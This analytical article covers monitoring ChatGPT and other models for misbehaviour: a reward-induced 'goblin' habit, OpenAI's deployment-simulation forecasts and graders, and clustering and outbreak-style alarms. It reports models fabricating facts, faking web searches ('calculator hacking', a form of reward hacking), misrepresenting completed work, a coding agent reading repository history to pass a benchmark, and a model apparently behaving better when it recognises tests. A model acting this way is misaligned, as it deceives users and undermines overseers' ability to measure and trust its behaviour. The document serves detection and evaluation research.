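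The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy *system prompt*, the standing instructions that set its personality. To find out why goblins also appeared without that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 10 mentions per 1,000 samples to 20, the rate without it might have risen from 1 to 2. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

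That conclusion is plausible, but another part of the training could have raised both rates. The figures from real use also look quite different, with mentions rising 40-fold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under Default. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two results. Perhaps the training comparison covered only one stage, or users' requests gave the model fewer chances to show the habit than the training tasks did.

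A stronger test would train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and compare their replies to ordinary prompts. Outsiders can run similar experiments on small open models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies how trained habits carry over to new contexts, includes a suitable dataset. The open model Qwen3-4B answered 10,000 ordinary requests under a nerdy system prompt that also told it to always include a goblin, and the dataset contains only the answers that did. For example, one reply to a user asking for the time in Perth mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The dataset teaches by example instead of by reward, so it can test whether a habit transfers between settings but not whether OpenAI's reward caused ChatGPT's habit.

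The last step is the reuse of model outputs. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example answers, some of which come from earlier models. If the earlier models mention goblins, the new one learns to mention them too, and its own answers may become examples for the next. GPT-5.5 could have picked up the habit this way, since its training data included examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

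OpenAI gives no count of these examples and no comparison with the data for older models. The faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, because that model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise in GPT-5.5 came through the data and how much through the reward.

### Why it took so long, and what 175% means

OpenAI normally notices a bug when an evaluation score collapses or a training metric jumps, and it can then look for the change that caused it. Neither signal appeared here. A single "little goblin" in an answer can seem charming, and only someone who reads many answers can notice the repetition. Even the November check included the word "goblin" only because one researcher had happened to see it in a few answers.

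The 175% figure was also a poor guide to importance, because OpenAI didn't publish a base rate with it. If 1 reply in 100,000 had mentioned a goblin before, the increase would add fewer than 2 such replies per 100,000, but if 1 in 100 had, it would add 1,750. The percentages don't show which word added more to the total, either. If "gremlin" had started out four times as common as "goblin", its 52% rise would have added more mentions than the 175% rise in "goblin" did.

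OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 175% increase is in a total or in a rate per reply. The distinction matters little in practice, because ChatGPT's user base can't have grown 2.75-fold in a few weeks. But a rate per reply would also depend on reply length. A version that writes twice as much could double its rate even if "goblin" made up the same share of its words.

A word search counts mentions of "goblin" exactly, but some of those mentions are appropriate. Suppose that 90 of every 100 early mentions came from conversations about fantasy. If the total rose to 275 and those 90 stayed the same, the inappropriate mentions would have risen from 10 to 185. That is a rise of 1,750%, compared with 175% for the total. When appropriate uses are common and steady, the total understates the early growth of a habit.

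### What users and testers could see

In the March 2026 discussion *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported that ChatGPT used "goblin" in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. Another user reported seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" about once an hour. Both reports may be accurate, but users who never saw these words had little reason to post, so the reports don't establish how common the words were across all users.

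The next month, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described a mostly unsuccessful attempt, lasting about an hour, to bring out the habit. It tested five GPT models with several short questions, asking each model every question ten times. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" 8 times out of 10 and GPT-5.5 never did. None of GPT-5.5's ten replies to an open question about fantasy and adventure mentioned a goblin.

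The author took ten replies without a goblin as evidence against a cause in the training rewards and leaned towards a quirk of coding personas. OpenAI's account soon contradicted that conclusion. A sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as about 26%, and a tester would need about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one goblin at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The questions were also unlikely to reveal the habit, because they called for one-word answers and the goblins appeared as stray metaphors in explanations.

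Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, was better placed to check the trend because it has its own traffic. It plotted each GPT model's use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words and confirmed the trend. In Codex, OpenAI had added an instruction telling GPT-5.5 not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that the instruction appeared twice. Later counts from Codex would therefore measure the combined effect of the model and the instruction, which was not present in Arena's traffic.

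### Excess vocabulary

Outsiders without traffic data can look for traces in published text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected without it. They used 14.4 million biomedical abstracts and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. Then they extended the 2021–2022 trend in a straight line to 2024 and compared this baseline with the actual shares.

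The comparison gives two measures. The *frequency ratio*, which is the observed share divided by the expected share, highlights rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. The *frequency gap*, which is the observed share minus the expected share, highlights common words such as "potential", which had a gap of 4.5 percentage points. This means a language model had probably worked on at least 4.5% of the abstracts. No word had a gap above 1 point in any year from 2013 to 2019.

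Combining words raises this minimum. The share of abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer marker words was 11.1 percentage points above the baseline, and the share with at least one of a separate group of ten common words was 11.0 points above it.

The latest results are far higher than earlier ones. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) analysed the full text of about 1.2 million papers and found signs of language models in 89% of those from December 2025. The figure for abstracts alone was 68%.

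Much of the difference from earlier estimates comes from a better formula. Let q be the observed share of texts with a marker word, h the share expected from human writers, m the share among texts that a model helped to write, and β the share of such texts. Then

q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h)/(m − h)

Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts (q), against an expected 33% (h). The simple gap is 17 percentage points, while the formula gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The researchers try many sets of marker words, exclude those whose estimates are too uncertain, and keep the one with the highest minimum. That set usually appears in nearly every text, which suggests that m is close to 1 and that the minimum is close to the true value. In simulations with a known answer, the method was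 off by less than 2 percentage points.

The simulations took the human baseline as known, but in real data it is the weakest part of the estimate. By December 2025, the baseline extends three years past the last data it is based on. People may have started to copy the style of language models, which would inflate the estimate, or to avoid the notorious words, which would lower it. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be small compared with that of direct AI editing. Their result is consistent with a mid-2025 survey in which more than 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing.

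The same method could show whether the word "goblin" was becoming more common in blog posts, for example. The frequency ratio would be a better measure than the frequency gap, because the word is too rare to produce a large gap. But published text rarely records which model helped to write it, and authors delete odd metaphors before publishing. The baseline would also fail from the end of April 2026, when people began writing about ChatGPT's goblins.

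A developer could use the method with fewer of these problems by comparing a new version's replies with the previous version's replies to similar requests, counting mentions per 1,000 words. Kobak and colleagues screened about 26,600 words without choosing any in advance, so a routine comparison might have found "goblin" in November 2025 without a researcher suspecting it first. With that many words, some will always become more frequent by chance. Kobak and colleagues dealt with this by setting their thresholds so that most words in ordinary years fell well below them, and a developer could set thresholds the same way by comparing pairs of older versions.

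## Twenty kinds of misbehaviour in sampled ChatGPT conversations

A word search can count mentions of goblins, but it can't find replies in which the model claims to have done work it didn't do. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a study that used AI graders to measure the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four successive versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model. They also tested whether OpenAI could have forecast each version's rates before releasing it.

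### What the sample contains

| Version | Dates of the sampled traffic | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

The grader labelled only the last reply in each sample, so the rates are per 100,000 replies. A rate per conversation would be higher. If 200 of every 100,000 replies show a failure and replies fail independently, a conversation with ten replies has about a 2% chance of containing at least one failure.

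The researchers excluded several kinds of conversations, including temporary chats and those from business accounts, OpenAI employees, the coding agent Codex, and software that calls the models directly. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat and don't cover most of the long, tool-heavy work that people give to agents.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception. "Fabricated Facts", for example, means presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't. To judge this, the grader (GPT-5 Thinking) read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Each category had its own grading instructions, which the researchers finalized before measuring.

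Even with a fixed grader, a version's failure rates vary over time. In the first three deployments, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within one version than between neighbouring versions. OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings while a version was in use, and people's requests changed too. But the largest changes mostly occurred between versions, so a twofold difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is much better evidence of a change in the model than a 20% difference.

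### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The forecasting method is called *deployment simulation*. The researchers take a random user message from the old model's traffic, along with the conversation before it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The grader then labels that reply. The share of replies with a failure is the forecast for the new model.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for tonight's train times. GPT-5.4 gets the same question in the same conversation before its release, and the grader checks whether it fakes a search. Replaying many such messages with both models compares them on identical requests, so a change in the mix of easy and hard tasks can't explain a difference between them.

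The main alternative is hand-written test questions, but models can often recognise these as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the samples from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The method simulates only one reply, so it doesn't capture how users would have responded to the new model. In early experiments, the researchers tried simulating several turns but found no meaningful improvement.

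The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

Calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. For example, a user who asked for the price of a hotel room in euros might get a price calculated from an exchange rate the model remembered, presented as something it had looked up. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

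According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. This implies a rate above the 322 per 100,000 for Fabricated Facts in GPT-5.4. In GPT-5.2, calculator hacking fell to 11.0 per 100,000.

The simulation forecast a further fall to 1.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain this 21-fold error, because the forecast implied roughly 12 cases in about 700,000 conversations and the grader found nearly 250.

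OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, used the earlier forecasts. It listed calculator hacking as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Calculator hacking then tripled but remained rare, at about 1 reply in 2,800.

The same simulation accurately forecast a closely related failure, "Lying About Tools". It predicted a rise from 65.0 to 198.2 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 206.8. So a good forecast for one tool-related failure doesn't guarantee a good one for another.

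OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that generation. The GPT-5.4 simulation had also shown very little of it, so how reassuring the new result is depends on how much more realistic the simulation has become.

### How good the forecasts were

The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

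| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Confirmation Hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional Reliance (encouraging unhealthy dependence) | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
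| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest test is whether the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in the rate of a misbehaviour. The researchers compared simulations of the new and old models, so any constant bias cancelled out. For example, the simulated rate of harassment fell from 34.2 with GPT-5.1 to 29.2 with GPT-5.2. The real rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0, so the predicted direction was right even though the simulated rates were only about half the real ones.

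Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses were extremism cases in which no model had failed the older test, so it predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7 of 10. The simulation was probably the better predictor, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

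The 92% figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* covers only the nine categories for which the older test exists, pooled over three releases, although the article gives it straight after mentioning the 20 categories. Across all 20, the simulation was right for 84% of the large changes.

Over the 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate well with the real rates, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every version. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both, but the worst error is 21-fold for the simulation and about fivefold for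 the no-change forecast.

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than assuming no change, but the data didn't support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If neither method had an advantage, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

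The score gives most weight to common failures, so a single category can decide the result. Without the Fabricated Facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. A copying error in the registered data also put GPT-5.2's rate in that category at 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the p-value was 0.20.

The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change was wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. In practice, the simulation is useful for warning of large changes, though it can miss one, as the calculator-hacking forecast shows.

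### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use or because people's conversations have changed since the old model's release. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations are the same in both cases, so any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the replay environment or chance. The remaining error, which is the gap between the two replays, comes from the change in conversations.

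The two errors multiply. Suppose a failure's real rate is 30 per 100,000, but replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10 and replaying the old model's conversations gives 5. The environment then accounts for a factor of 3 and the changed conversations for a factor of 2, so the estimate from the old conversations is six times too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

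Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search may return different results a month later, and a coding agent may need files that have changed. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

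For coding agents, the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed an AI judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

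Later tests were a little less successful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, and the judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Treating the two counts as independent gives a reduction of between 30% and 70%.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of Astra's good behaviour could be a response to being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the good behaviour, but it can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning.

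Improving the simulation makes it harder to track forecasts over time. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the simulation so much in the meantime.

### Zeros and small counts

Many of these failures are so rare that a large sample may contain none. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no cases in N independent replies is (1 − θ)^N, or about e^(−Nθ). Setting this to 5% gives Nθ ≈ 3. A failure with a true rate of 3 per 100,000 therefore has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 replies, while one with a rate of 1 per 100,000 has only a 63% chance. If a sample of that size contains no cases, the rate is probably below 3 per 100,000, but not necessarily zero.

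Zeros also cause trouble when an analyst compares rates, because nothing can be divided by zero. Williams and colleagues used *Jeffreys smoothing*, which replaces the observed rate K/N with

(K + ½)/(N + 1)

Zero cases in 100,000 replies then count as 0.5 per 100,000. With 250 cases, the adjustment makes almost no difference. But if one version has no cases in 200,000 replies and the next has none in 700,000, the smoothed rates are 0.25 and 0.07 per 100,000. The rate appears to fall 3.5-fold, although only the sample size changed.

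A single case may not be enough to notice a new kind of failure. When the researchers used an AI auditor to search for failures that weren't on their list, they assumed it would reliably find only those with at least ten cases in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% risk of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. To meet that limit, a failure must have about 20 expected cases in the 700,000 conversations, a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. This is about the same as the rate needed to see at least one case in a sample of 100,000 conversations, one-seventh the size.

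Measuring a change takes more cases than detecting a failure. If two versions have k₁ and k₂ cases in samples of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

With ten expected cases in each sample, chance alone can produce a twofold difference. About 90% of the ratios between the two observed counts will fall within a factor of 2.1 of the true ratio. With 100 expected cases in each sample, the factor is 1.26.

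OpenAI used this calculation to check its simulation of GPT-5.5. For disallowed content, the median gap between simulated and real rates was 1.2-fold, and most gaps were small enough to be noise. For misaligned behaviour, the median gap was 1.5-fold, and several were too large to be noise.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

For rare failures, even a very accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms. Let s be the grader's *sensitivity* (the share of real failures that it flags), f the share of faultless replies that it flags by mistake, and π the true failure rate. The observed rate q is then

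q = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

Suppose a grader flags 35 of every 100,000 replies. It catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 30 of every 100,000 faultless replies. The true rate is

(0.00035 − 0.00030)/(0.80 − 0.00030) = 0.0000625

or about 6 per 100,000. The grader finds 5 of these 6 or so failures and adds 30 false alarms. It is right about 99.97% of faultless replies, yet six out of seven flags are wrong.

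The result depends heavily on f. If the grader wrongly flags 25 replies per 100,000 instead of 30, the true rate doubles to 12.5. Estimating f directly takes a lot of work, because checking 100,000 faultless replies by hand would turn up only about 30 false alarms, give or take 5 or 6. Checking the flagged replies takes much less. If people review 350 flags and find that 50 are correct, the estimate is 35 × (50/350)/0.80, which is again about 6 per 100,000. The margin of error from the review is less than 2 per 100,000 in either direction.

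Sensitivity is harder to measure, because someone has to find failures that the grader missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a different grader, which monitors coding agents, caught 97.6% of serious cases in a test on 21 real transcripts and 69% in a test on 63 borderline ones. Both sets are small, and if reviewers found the transcripts through an earlier monitor, the sets would underrepresent failures that such monitors tend to miss.

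If f is the same for two versions, false alarms cancel out of the difference between their rates but still distort the ratio. Suppose the calculator-hacking grader wrongly flagged 5 of every 100,000 replies. If it also caught every real case, the true rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would be about 6 and 30 per 100,000, a fivefold rise instead of the observed threefold one.

The actual false-alarm rate for calculator hacking is probably lower than that. The same grader flagged 1.7 per 100,000 simulated GPT-5.4 replies, so nearly all of the 35.2 are genuine unless false alarms are much more common in real traffic.

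The numbers for Fabricated Facts, the category that decided the comparison with the no-change assumption, are less trustworthy. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations makes the grader flag fabrication where there is none, and that this may affect some versions more than others. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the grader also has lower precision, so more of its flags are wrong.

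### WildChat: the same method with public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work on the same project at OpenAI, tested this approach in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat with five newer models and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

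The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In a direct comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found average errors of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a failure that affects 1 reply in 300 from one that affects 1 in 30,000, but not to detect a 50% rise.

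Outsiders tracking failures across versions mainly need to know which version has more of them. For each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models once by their WildChat rate and once by their real rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, swapping first and third place among five models gives a correlation of 0.6. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, their predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

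Outsiders also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat did worst on the six categories most relevant to agents, including Lying About Tools and calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned behaviour, unless the larger figure is a kind of average that a few very large errors can dominate. Within this group, however, WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, probably because a short question is enough to trigger it.

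Most WildChat conversations are too short to show how a model behaves in a long task with many tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

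## Finding failures that were on no list

The graders for OpenAI's 20 categories follow written instructions, so they can count a failure only after someone has described it. A model that misleads people in a new way could score zero in every category. To find such failures, developers now have AI models read conversations without a list of known failures and describe what went wrong.

### From a worsening mood to a diagnosis

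Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method that starts from users' reactions:

1. A reasoning model, acting as a judge, looks through stored ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change, and quotes its evidence.
3. AI models cluster the diagnoses and summarise each cluster.
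4. Researchers compare the results between model versions.

After the fake search, a user might write from the platform that there is no 9:40 train. The judge can use that complaint to find the model's earlier claim that it had searched.

A ChatGPT user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The macro deleted whole rows, and the user lost the data. The mistake became clear only when the user complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue. A grader that labels one reply at a time would probably miss this, because each offer is harmless by itself.

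Some failures are found by luck. The judge flagged one conversation because the user seemed distressed, but the distress was in messages the user was drafting to someone else. The actual problem was that ChatGPT had polished a gift card request that looked like part of a romance scam.

Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Mood is therefore a useful place to start but a poor filter. If 10% of conversations show a worsening mood and violations are twice as common in them as in the rest, a judge that examines only those conversations will miss 82% of the conversations with violations (0.9/1.1).

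The judges also found known differences between versions from the text alone. GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5 and was more honest. These results matched comments on social media and OpenAI's release notes. They are a good check on the method, but they don't measure how many unknown failures it misses. Sheahan gives no rates for the published examples and doesn't link them to versions.

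When users' moods worsen, they reveal a mistake without meaning to report it. A mistake may therefore seem rarer in a new version only because that version apologises more charmingly and fewer users get upset.

On a test set with expert labels, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older reasoning model o3, which was better than the still older o1, mainly because the stronger models found more of the real problems. An analyst who upgrades the judge between two model versions will therefore tend to find more failures in the later version even if it fails no more often. Problems were more common in the test set than in real traffic, so a larger share of the judge's flags would be wrong in normal use.

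### Failures that users like

A search for users whose mood worsens will miss failures that please them. OpenAI had this problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Before the launch, the small group of users who tested the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and went ahead. User feedback did help reveal the problem within days of the full launch.

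Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured something similar in Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were being watched. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgement, often because they expressed regret. A mood search could therefore find many of the users who expressed regret, but few of those who had adopted a false belief.

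Sharma and colleagues measured how common these problems were without relying on mood. A small model screened 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and a larger one rated those that passed. Of every 100,000 conversations, 76 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and 48 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. But the researchers had to define the problem first, so this approach can't replace an open-ended search.

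### Clustering conversations

In 2024, Anthropic built a more general tool for open-ended searches, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the user's task. Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups nearby embeddings, and a model gives each group a title and description. An analyst can then browse the groups on a map and colour them by size or growth rate.

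In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected problems after it released a Claude model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Clio also exposed a network of accounts that were generating spam for search engines. Their conversations formed a large cluster, although none broke the rules on its own.

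Tamkin and colleagues treat the clusters as leads that need checking. Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent, and it isn't useful for finding rare behaviours. Its results also depend on what the summaries describe. If they describe the user's task, fake searches for trains will be grouped with other travel questions and fake searches for hotel prices with other hotel questions, so no cluster of fake searches will form. Summaries of what the assistant did wrong, as in Sheahan's method, would group the fake searches together.

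*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The tool summarises each action, leaving out the details of the task, then highlights kinds of action that are more common in one group, such as one model's runs, than in the others. It doesn't need an unhappy user or a list of failures. On Commit0, a coding test, it showed that MiniMax-M2.5 read the project's history unusually often. The history still contained the code the model was supposed to write. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

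Across three sets of agent runs, a person following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first confirmed misbehaviour within about four actions. Random sampling would take 6 to 23 times as many. But Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group and works less well when every group has the same failure. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 faked searches equally often, comparing them would not reveal the failure.

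Privacy protections can hide new failures, which are likely to show up first in small clusters and odd details. In its ordinary runs, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, though Anthropic drops this rule for safety investigations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. *Urania* (2025) offers formal privacy guarantees, but its summaries lose detail. Their topics had a similarity of 0.72 to those in summaries without the guarantees at the weakest privacy setting, and 0.08 at the strictest.

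### How much is still unseen

A developer also needs to know when to stop looking. One way to decide is to use the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists can use to judge what share of animals belong to species they haven't seen yet. If 60 failure types each appear exactly once in 1,000 agent sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new type is about 60/1,000, or 6%.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, of which at most 1,033 had failed. The failures fell into 538 clusters, so the average cluster had fewer than two sessions. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%.

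The limit applies to one system and one mix of tasks, so a new version needs a new count. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the failures, since merging clusters makes fewer failures look new. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) notes that there is no single correct way to divide failures.

### When a cluster becomes an alarm

Once a cluster exists, the developer can count its cases every week and look for an unusual rise. The clusters must stay fixed, because rerunning k-means each week would change what counts as a case.

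Public health agencies do the same with diseases, often using methods based on the Farrington algorithm. As *EpiExploreR* describes it, the algorithm predicts this week's count from past weeks and raises a warning if the actual count exceeds the 95th percentile of the prediction. Suppose a developer grades a random sample of the same size each week and expects 20 fake searches. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the 95th percentile is 28, so 29 or more fake searches would raise a warning.

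*Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* gives the formula for a newer version, the flexible Farrington algorithm:

log μ = θ + βt + δ

Here μ is the expected count in week t, θ sets the general level, β is the trend and δ adjusts for the season. The algorithm gives less weight to past outbreaks, which would otherwise raise the threshold and could hide the next one. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for COVID-19 in England. An AI developer whose sample size varies can add the logarithm of the sample size to the right-hand side, so that a bigger sample doesn't look like an outbreak. If a failure grows slowly, the trend term can include that growth in the expected count, so the failure looks normal.

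Farrington-type methods may not suit AI failures, which often have small counts and a short history. In a hospital test in *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, the Farrington method detected six of seven outbreaks of common germs but gave too many false alarms. A simpler method based on the normal distribution detected all seven.

A weekly threshold is also slow to detect modest rises. If the expected number of fake searches goes from 20 to 25, the chance of exceeding 28 is about 24% a week, so the alarm takes about four weeks on average. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

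Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is this week's count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit h. With μ = 20, k = 2.5 and h = 16, weekly counts of 27, 25, 28, 26 and 27 give sums of 4.5, 7, 12.5, 16 and 20.5. No count is above 28, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in the fifth week.

With these settings, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in four years. A weekly threshold would have to be 32 to match that rate, and would then take about 14 weeks on average to detect the rise from 20 to 25, compared with about seven for the CUSUM.

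In real data, reducing false alarms also delays detection. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* tested several methods on a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. The best method detected 60% of outbreaks within a week when a false alarm was allowed about once every 200 days, but 27% when one was allowed only every 1,000 days. A simulation study, *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, concluded that no method it tested was reliable enough alone for a large surveillance system.

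### Fifty clusters and 130 false alarms

A developer who tests 50 clusters every week runs 50 × 52 = 2,600 tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer will get about 130 false alarms a year, or 2.5 a week. If one real failure also starts to grow each month and triggers one alarm, only 12 of the year's 142 alarms, or about 8%, will be real.

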